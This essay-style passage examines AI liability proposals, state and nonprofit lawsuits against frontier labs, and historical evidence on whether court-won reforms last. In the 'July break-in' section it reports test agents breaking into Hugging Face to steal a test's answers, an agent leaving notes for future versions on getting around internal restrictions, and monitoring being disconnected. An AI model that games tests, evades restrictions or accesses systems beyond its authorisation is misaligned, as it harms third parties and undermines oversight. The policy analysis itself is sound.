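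AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a limited incident that reveals a much larger danger. Weil concedes that the damages he proposes could give companies a strong reason to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the larger danger.

Suppose the lab in the example can spend $50 million to isolate its agents from the internet during tests. This lowers the chance of an incident from 10% to 1% but leaves the agents just as willing to break out, so the expected uncompensable loss stays at $500 million. Or the lab can spend $150 million on training that makes the agents less willing to break out, which halves both the chance of an incident and the uncompensable loss. The table adds the cost of each choice to the punitive damages the lab would expect.

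| Choice | Charge fixed at $5 billion | Charge recalculated as *U*/*q* |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Isolate the agents** | **$100 million** | $550 million |
| **Retrain the model** | $400 million | **$400 million** |

If the charge stays at $5 billion, isolating the agents is by far the cheapest choice. If the court recalculates the charge, a lab that isolated its agents would owe $50 billion for an incident, and retraining the model would be the better choice. But the court would have to know how much the lab had lowered the chance of an incident, and the lab might not be able to pay $50 billion.

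Weil's own answer is to charge most for incidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He would measure this by an elasticity: how much the catastrophic risk falls, in percent, when a company reduces one kind of incident by 1% in the most cost-effective way. The expected charges for all kinds of incident would still have to add up to *U*:

*q*₁*P*₁ + *q*₂*P*₂ + … = *U*

A chatbot's bad medical advice might lead to lawsuits more often than an agent's break-in does. If correcting the advice did nothing to reduce the catastrophic risk, the court would put the whole charge on break-ins, and the patient would receive only ordinary compensation. That works if the cheapest way to prevent break-ins is to improve the model. If the cheapest way is to isolate the agents, break-ins should also get a low weight, and there may be no incident left to which the court can apply the charge.

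Weil acknowledges that the plan would also work badly if catastrophes came without warning shots, or if executives expected none. If a model behaved well until it could take control, its developer would owe no damages before then. Required insurance might still help, because an insurer can refuse cover without waiting for an incident.

Many critics would rather regulate AI before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1984) compared regulation with liability in general and found that regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or is likely to avoid being sued. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, which is a reason to use both approaches. But Weil's full plan needs new legislation, and supporters of lawsuits often turn to the courts because legislatures have failed to act. A legislature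 willing to pass his plan could probably pass safety rules too.

### The July break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of its agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, according to an August 3 letter to Sam Altman from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general.

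The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and counted more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI said it learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The letter also cites press reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In one case, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how to get around the company's internal restrictions. In earlier tests, the monitoring systems had been disconnected.

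The 15 attorneys general listed 11 categories of documents for OpenAI to keep and told it to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also wanted OpenAI to halt the hacking tests, but their letter could not force it to. The demand to keep documents had more force, because a court can penalize a company that destroys evidence when it knows a lawsuit is likely. Records of experimental agents may be especially easy to lose, since a lab can run and delete thousands of agents in a day.

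The break-in resembles the warning shots in Weil's plan. It harmed a company that could sue, and it showed that OpenAI could lose track of hundreds of capable agents for days. But the cheapest response may be better isolation, which would make the tests safer without showing whether the model would behave well with real internet access.

### What the states want

Iowa's October suit includes a separate count on agent testing, and all eight states that sued that day want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such an order would make alignment research a condition of OpenAI's most ambitious work. But there is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values. A judge would have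 to let OpenAI define one, appoint an expert to define it, or treat the order as a ban.

Florida had already asked for something similar in a motion filed on September 28, which seeks to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the evidence, which includes the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. The motion also asks the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and limit the chatbot's use of first-person language.

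Florida's lawyers made good use of Altman's public support for slowing AI down, writing of OpenAI and Altman, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, which is different from accepting an order that binds only OpenAI. Altman's support for a slowdown is also the subject of an antitrust suit by chatbot subscribers.

Florida filed the motion in a suit that accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The suit's focus may weaken the motion. Before trial, a judge normally protects what the plaintiff could win at the end of the case, and it isn't obvious that a state harmed by ChatGPT's conversations could win control over how OpenAI trains its next model. A federal judge had sent the case back to Florida's courts by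 mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so a state judge will decide the motion, which was still pending in mid-November.

After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. This is closer to what people worried about loss of control want than anything else a company has announced in response to a state's suit. But the timing is weak evidence that the motion caused the pause, because more agent incidents had come to light the week before and OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results. OpenAI can also end the pause whenever it decides the safeguards are good enough, which it couldn't do under a court order.

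California's suit, filed on November 16, is narrower and probably stronger, because it mainly concerns what OpenAI has already said and done. The state says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. It wants a court to change OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take any profits from the risky conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

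The highest courts of Oklahoma, Ohio and Maryland have rejected public nuisance claims over opioids, but California's courts have been more open to nuisance claims. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's case differs because it did not want its agents to attack anyone, but California can argue that the company knew they might and ran the tests anyway.

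California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. For eighty losses of control, OpenAI would pay at most $200,000, which is trivial for the company. If the court instead counted each of a million customers who had relied on misleading assurances, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

### The suit to freeze development

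On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one when they sued. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

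They are suing under the same unfair competition law as California, which lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build better versions of themselves, over and over
- trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks) or something smarter still
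- deploying AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers could lose control of

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis because unauthorized access to a computer can break state and federal law, though those laws usually require intent. No statute forbids a company from building artificial general intelligence, so to challenge that work the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that it is unfair or creates a public nuisance.

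The nonprofits also have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that the practice they challenge cost them money or property. In 2023 California's highest court held that an advocacy group can meet this test if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter the practice, provided it did not do so just to bring the lawsuit. The nonprofits say that Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to address AI risks. The companies will probably ask whether it did so in response to their conduct or because it had chosen a new cause. Federal courts took a stricter view of this kind of claim in 2024, so the plaintiffs have good reason to stay in state court.

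The nonprofits can't collect damages under this law. That removes one common reason for settling quietly, since the companies can't pay an injured client to drop the case.

Much of the complaint, filed by Platkin LLP with the nonprofit LASST, consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites a paper in which Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity." It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly." A court can generally use a company's statements as evidence against it. The judges in the collider case could call catastrophe a fantasy, but these statements make it hard for the defendants here to do the same.

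Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Altman said in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world." Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, when he did not run an AI company. A general prediction about the technology also doesn't prove that a particular company's next model will be dangerous. If plaintiffs won by using quotations like these, executives would have a strong incentive to stop warning the public.

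The complaint also describes real incidents, including attempts by agents to enter a university library and an Australian health database. The incidents it lists at the start involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can argue that a judge should not freeze their work over what competitors did.

The companies' best defense may be that the decision belongs to legislators. California's appeals courts have allowed judges to decline unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI would be an extreme example. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to commission outside safety reviews under a White House accord, and they can argue that this shows the government is already dealing with the problem. The plaintiffs can answer that the accord has no deadline and no penalties. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits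 are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the plaintiffs' evidence of danger substantial but the case for this injunction much harder to make. He also objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, even though engineers can't predict everything an aircraft will do either.

Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble writing the order. Suppose a new model is better at biology than the company's best existing model but worse at hacking. The judge would have to decide whether it counts as "more capable," and a company can't fairly be punished for breaking a rule nobody can apply. The freeze would also leave existing systems in use, including the kinds of agents that attacked Hugging Face. The lab with the strongest model would keep its lead over the other defendants, while companies outside the case could keep developing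 more capable models.

Getting a freeze before trial would be especially difficult. California normally requires private plaintiffs to post a bond that covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A bond equal to 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its May 2026 rate, would be $470 million. The state doesn't have to post a bond, which gives California's attorney general an advantage over the nonprofits.

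As of November 13, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

### Did the chatbot cases lead to these suits?

Florida's motion grew out of a chatbot case. The state already had a judge and a team of lawyers from its suit against OpenAI, so it could respond to the summer's incidents by filing a motion. The eight states that sued in October had also been preparing to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT before the break-in. Iowa asked to hire its outside lawyers in April, and the Hugging Face attack gave it grounds for another count.

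California and the nonprofits, by contrast, filed new cases that don't depend on an injured ChatGPT user. Hugging Face detected the July attack and OpenAI announced it, not discovery in the chatbot suits. California would probably have had enough evidence to sue even if no family had sued OpenAI.

The nonprofits' complaint still has personal and institutional links to the earlier harm lawsuits. Matthew Platkin, who filed it, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta over harm to young users in 2023. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups, the sort of organizations that had spent years campaigning over social media. LASST, by contrast, came from AI safety work. Some of these people gained experience from the earlier cases and a reason to think courts would listen, but they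 have no precedent to rely on, because no appeals court has yet decided whether an AI company is liable for what its chatbot told a user.

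## What makes a reform won in court last?

Reforms won in court tend to last when someone other than the defendant has the power to enforce them and a reason to keep doing so. American anesthesiologists developed safety standards from their malpractice claims, and their insurers then rewarded doctors who followed them. Facebook, by contrast, accepted a 20-year privacy order in 2012 and, according to the government, began breaking it within months. Legislatures can also undo or prevent gains, as Congress did in 2005 when it shielded gun makers from most suits.

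### Does liability make products safer?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that lawsuits add little to the safety of widely sold products because customers and regulators already punish dangerous ones. For example, Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react much less when injuries are rare, delayed or hard to trace to the product. Much of the harm that the chatbot plaintiffs allege is of this kind.

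Evidence that lawsuits do little to improve safety comes from industries where the threat of suits rose steeply. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on injury claims and legal defense in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before. Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced about two suits a year in the late 1970s and 217 a year by the mid-1980s, and the vaccine did not change. John Graham studied car deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no detectable effect of liability. He also examined five safety problems in vehicles and concluded that regulators and concern for reputation would eventually have produced every improvement, though lawsuits may have sped some up.

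Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies compare strict liability with the older negligence rules, so they don't show how safe products would be if injured customers couldn't sue at all. Aircraft are also a poor guide to other products, because much of the technology that keeps a plane safe also makes it fly. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large companies indicated that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did. But the lawsuits often gave them no clear idea of what to change. If so, liability may fail to improve safety even when companies take it seriously.

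In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to estimate the effect on accidents. Mother Jones (2013) reports that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% because owners flew less at night, retired old aircraft and took other precautions once they could no longer sue the maker. The result probably doesn't carry over to a suicidal 16-year-old using a chatbot, who has much less control over their own risk than a pilot does.

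The most useful study for AI is Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), which concerns medical devices, a field that changes fairly quickly. It followed 45 companies from 1995 to 2020 and included 37 mass litigations, which covered 215,483 cases, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. A company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device while plaintiffs were suing it over that type of device. The suits lasted about seven years on average, and the number of new products recovered soon after the suits ended.

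Devices introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than earlier ones. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients had used each device, so some of the drop could reflect lower use. They also counted safety patents, which became more common during the suits and fell back to their earlier level afterwards. The companies' extra interest in safety research lasted only as long as the legal pressure, but the devices that came out of it seem to have stayed safer.

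Liability can also fall on the wrong company. In the 1990s, suppliers of the plastics in medical implants faced a surge in legal risk over products they hadn't designed. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that the development of new implant technology fell sharply as a result.

### Evidence from malpractice

Researchers have studied doctors far more than manufacturers, because states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued and five found limited evidence of one. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that the review might have missed a real effect by combining subtle legal changes with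 other measures of risk. Doctors often don't know their state's law, so a small change in it may not affect how they work.

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced doctors' legal risk without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but Courtemanche and Garuccio openly acknowledge the main weakness of the research, which is that a study that finds no effect may have been too imprecise to detect one.

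Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that had no caps. They estimated that the caps raised preventable injuries in hospitals by 10 to 15%, but did not find a rise in deaths. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, was surprised that caps made any difference. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, insurers pay most of the claims, and a careless doctor's premium rarely goes up. An AI company bears more of the cost of its own mistakes than an insured doctor does, so malpractice research may understate how much lawsuits could influence it.

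Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, suggest a reason for the mixed results. In their data, the legal standard for treatment mattered more than the size of damages. Care seemed to improve when states raised that standard, but did not get worse when states capped damages.

### How anesthesiologists used their claims

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries. Their insurance premiums rose sharply. In 1984, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began asking insurers for access to their files on closed claims (Cheney, 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). Volunteer anesthesiologists read the files at the insurers' offices and recorded what had gone wrong, without naming the patient, doctor or hospital. By 1999,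 the project had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

The files revealed accidents too rare for any one hospital to study. In 14 of the first 900 claims, a young, healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. Across the whole database, many of the deaths and brain injuries came from breathing problems, such as a tube placed in the esophagus instead of the windpipe. The society used these findings when it wrote standards requiring devices that measure oxygen in the blood and detect carbon dioxide in the breath. Cheney thinks the society might have adopted the standards anyway, but the claims were the only substantial national evidence it had.

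Insurers then gave doctors a financial reason to comply. Some offered discounts to anesthesiologists who followed the monitoring standards, according to *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990). At three insurers, anesthesiologists' premiums fell from 5.0 times the lowest premium to 3.5 or 3.0 times (Pierce, *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*).

Death and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. Cheney, who directed the project, points out that this share could have fallen just because more patients sued over minor injuries. The lower premiums suggest that severe injuries did become less common.

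AI companies could pool incident records in a similar way, and insurers could offer discounts to companies that met a common standard. But the companies would have to share the records much sooner, because an anesthesia claim took about five years to reach the database and most chatbots aren't in use that long.

### Facebook's two privacy orders

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred the company for 20 years from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy program every two years.

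Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, did not stop the company's most famous privacy failure. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it but had a friend who did. Its creator passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. The public learned the scale of the problem in March 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

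In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by, among other things, misleading users about how much of their data their friends' apps could collect. Facebook had removed a warning about this data collection from its privacy settings page about four months after the order took effect. It agreed to pay $5 billion, which was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had ever obtained. Its share price had risen in April when it told investors to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion.

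The new order, also for 20 years, addressed some of the old one's weaknesses. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally every quarter, and a committee of independent directors had to oversee privacy. The FTC gained more control over the choice of assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because it did not change Facebook's business model and gave the company broad protection over its past conduct.

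In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of breaking the second order too. It alleged that Meta had misled parents about who their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and proposed barring the company from profiting from minors' data. Meta denied the charges and challenged the proceedings in court. But this time the FTC could cite the assessor's findings of gaps in the privacy program. The stronger rules had made problems easier for the government to see, though they hadn't guaranteed compliance.

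Other companies have broken privacy orders. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over its tracking of Safari users, less than a year after accepting a privacy order. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million because it had used phone numbers collected for account security to target advertising, despite a 2011 order. We can't tell from these cases how often companies obey, since an order that works attracts little attention.

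### Monitors and consent decrees

The best statistics on court-supervised reform come from police departments, many of which have accepted consent decrees (court-enforced settlements) after federal investigations. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) studied 23 of the places involved and estimated that civil rights suits against the police fell by 23 to 36%. Goh (2020) found about 29% fewer killings by police where a court-appointed monitor supervised the decree, but no clear drop where the government only investigated. The government tends to step in when a department is at its worst, so some improvement might have come anyway. The results also may not carry over to AI companies, which, unlike police departments, could gain market share by evading a decree.

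Boeing's case shows what can happen without an independent monitor. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, and in January 2021 the company avoided prosecution over the plane by paying $2.5 billion and promising to improve its compliance program. The Justice Department decided a monitor was unnecessary. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May, the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement.

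In 2012, the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop money laundering and agreed to a monitor. A customer asked to see one of the monitor's reports, and in 2016 a judge ordered the release of a redacted version, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year. The bank completed its agreement, but outsiders have little way of judging how much it changed.

### Six conditions for durability

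These cases suggest six conditions that should make a reform last. Each comes with a question that an outsider could try to answer.

- **The company's costs rise with the harm it causes.** Would it pay more next year if injuries doubled?
- **The rules bind its competitors.** Could a customer get the restricted product from someone else?
- **An independent monitor can publish.** Would the public learn of a serious failure without a leak?
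- **Penalties are large beside the profit from disobeying.** If a breach earns $1 billion and has a 25% chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion.
- **An agency or statute outlives the case.** Who will enforce the rules after the lawyers have moved on?
- **The terms cover the next product.** Do they still apply if the company renames or replaces what it sells?

The table scores the main reforms from the earlier cases. For opioids, it covers the settlement with the three largest distributors, and for chatbots, the companies' own changes and new state laws.

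| Condition | Tobacco | Opioids | Meta | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost rises with harm** | Partly: a charge on each pack, however harmful | No: fixed total | No: fixed total | No |
| **Binds competitors** | Yes: state laws charge companies that didn't sign | Partly: covers the largest distributors | Not yet: depends on YouTube and TikTok | Partly: only under state laws |
| **Monitor can publish** | No | Partly: regulators see the shared data | Partly: full audits stay confidential | No |
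| **Penalties large beside profit** | Partly: large, but smokers paid most of the cost | Partly: large, but spread over 18 years | No: about 2% of 2024 profit each year | No |
| **Agency or statute** | Yes: the FDA, and payments with no end date | Yes: existing drug regulators | Partly: a court, for up to ten years | Partly: a few state laws |
| **Covers the next product** | No: e-cigarettes escaped most limits | Partly: applies to other controlled drugs | No: covers Facebook and Instagram | Partly: OpenAI's voluntary tests |

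The tobacco column fits the theory fairly well. State laws protected the price rise from outside competition, and it has lasted more than 25 years, but a new product got around many of the advertising limits. Facebook's 2012 order met the last two conditions, since it put the FTC in charge of enforcement and covered later products. It failed the condition on a monitor and probably the one on the size of the penalty.

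These six conditions could easily be wrong because they are drawn from a few well-known cases, but some testable predictions follow from them. Meta's daily time limit should disappear or weaken after 2031 if YouTube and TikTok haven't accepted similar rules. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance should become less prominent once the lawsuits end, unless a law or order requires them. If OpenAI still publishes demanding results in 2031 with nobody forcing it to, voluntary reforms are more durable than these conditions imply.

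### How Congress ended the gun suits

From 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers, many arguing that careless sales practices had created a public nuisance. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government and several cities to add safety locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and restrict which dealers sold its products. No other large manufacturer joined. Gun owners boycotted the company and its sales collapsed. Its British owner, which had bought it for more than $100 million in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debt. The incoming Bush administration did not enforce the agreement.

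In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss pending ones. Many state legislatures had already blocked such suits. One exception in the act covers companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act blocked Mexico's suit against American manufacturers.

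The cities that sued gun makers had won little in court by 2005, so when Congress shielded the industry from such suits that year, it removed a legal threat more than it undid working reforms. AI companies would have a harder time getting the same protection, because Republican attorneys general in Florida, Iowa and Kansas are among those suing OpenAI. Gun makers never faced that kind of opposition from their political allies.

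### Limits on AI liability and state law

Some proposals would give AI companies narrower protection from lawsuits. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish certain technical information. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests letting developers volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorizes. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over users' misuse of their models.

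Ball's plan could meet several of the conditions for durability, because the inspectors would remain after any one case ended. Much would depend on what counts as misuse. OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, so a broad definition could block suits like the one his parents brought. Developers would also choose among competing inspectors and might pick the most lenient. The government would have to prevent this, and Ball's plan tries to guard against it.

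Other efforts target state laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them, though not those protecting children. But Axios reports that in early 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable." The bill would have made developers disclose their safety and child-protection plans. An executive order can't by itself cancel a state law or stop a family from suing, but a broad enough act of Congress could do both.

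Chatbot cases have helped produce new laws. Megan Garcia campaigned for California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. New York passed a similar law that its attorney general enforces. Another new California law, AB 316, stops a company that built or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously.

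These laws apply to companies that nobody has sued, and they don't expire when a case settles. But they are fairly easy to satisfy, and neither chatbot law does much to regulate how a model is trained. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, told Axios that requirements prompted by the cases would be narrower than some advocates want, but that the cases could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated."

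### Can competitors agree to be careful?

A company has less reason to abandon a costly safeguard if its competitors have adopted it too. But competitors who agree to limit their products may break antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Subscribers could claim that they are paying for worse chatbots than competition would have given them.

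If the subscribers' only evidence is public statements, they will probably struggle. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough without facts suggesting an agreement. A doctrine dating from 1961 also allows companies to jointly ask the government for a rule that would restrict competition. A private deal to delay new models would be much riskier. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety.

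Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors claim that an agreement between them promotes safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to avoid competing on safety.

The tobacco settlement survived an antitrust challenge. A cigarette wholesaler argued that the settlement had created a cartel that raised prices. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the wholesaler had described an antitrust violation, but held that the companies were immune because negotiating a settlement with the states counted as petitioning the government. Meta's deal is similar in that YouTube and TikTok would make their commitments to the states. Calvert thinks the two companies may prefer that to being sued, and Pennsylvania's attorney general has said the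 states will keep pursuing other technology companies.

For AI companies that want common limits, a statute or a settlement with the states is therefore safer than a private agreement. Dario Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in November that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because company lawyers may tell executives to stop discussing a slowdown.

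### Writing an order for the next model

A court that takes three years to decide a case will often rule on a product that no longer exists. OpenAI retired GPT-4o after 21 months. Ball writes that developers make small changes to their models almost weekly, so an auditor who tests a chatbot once a year may see only one of about 50 versions. He recommends attaching rules to the company instead of the model, so that they cover its research practices and everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. Ball was writing about regulation, but a judge or attorney general could draft an order the same way.

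The order still has to be specific. Federal courts must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, and "build safe chatbots" would not be enough. An order could instead apply to any chatbot the company offers to the public and require it to pass a test before each major release. For example, a monitor could run new conversations with simulated suicidal users and require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 produce a dangerous reply. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous replies in *n* independent conversations would be

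0.999ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. If a model got through 3,000 conversations without a failure, the monitor could therefore be 95% confident that it met the standard. A test of 100 conversations would prove much less, since a model that failed twice as often as allowed would still have an 82% chance of passing.

The monitor would have to write new test conversations for each release, because a company could train its model on the old ones. It would also have to test the whole product, including any filters, and repeat the test after significant updates. Even a model that met the standard could have about 1,000 dangerous conversations a week, given how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans.

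Companies can also ask a court to change an order when circumstances have changed significantly. This is useful if a safeguard turns out to hurt users or a better one becomes available. But an AI company could ask every time it releases a new model, arguing that the old problem is gone. To guard against this, the order could keep the existing safeguards in force until the monitor has tested the new model and published the results.
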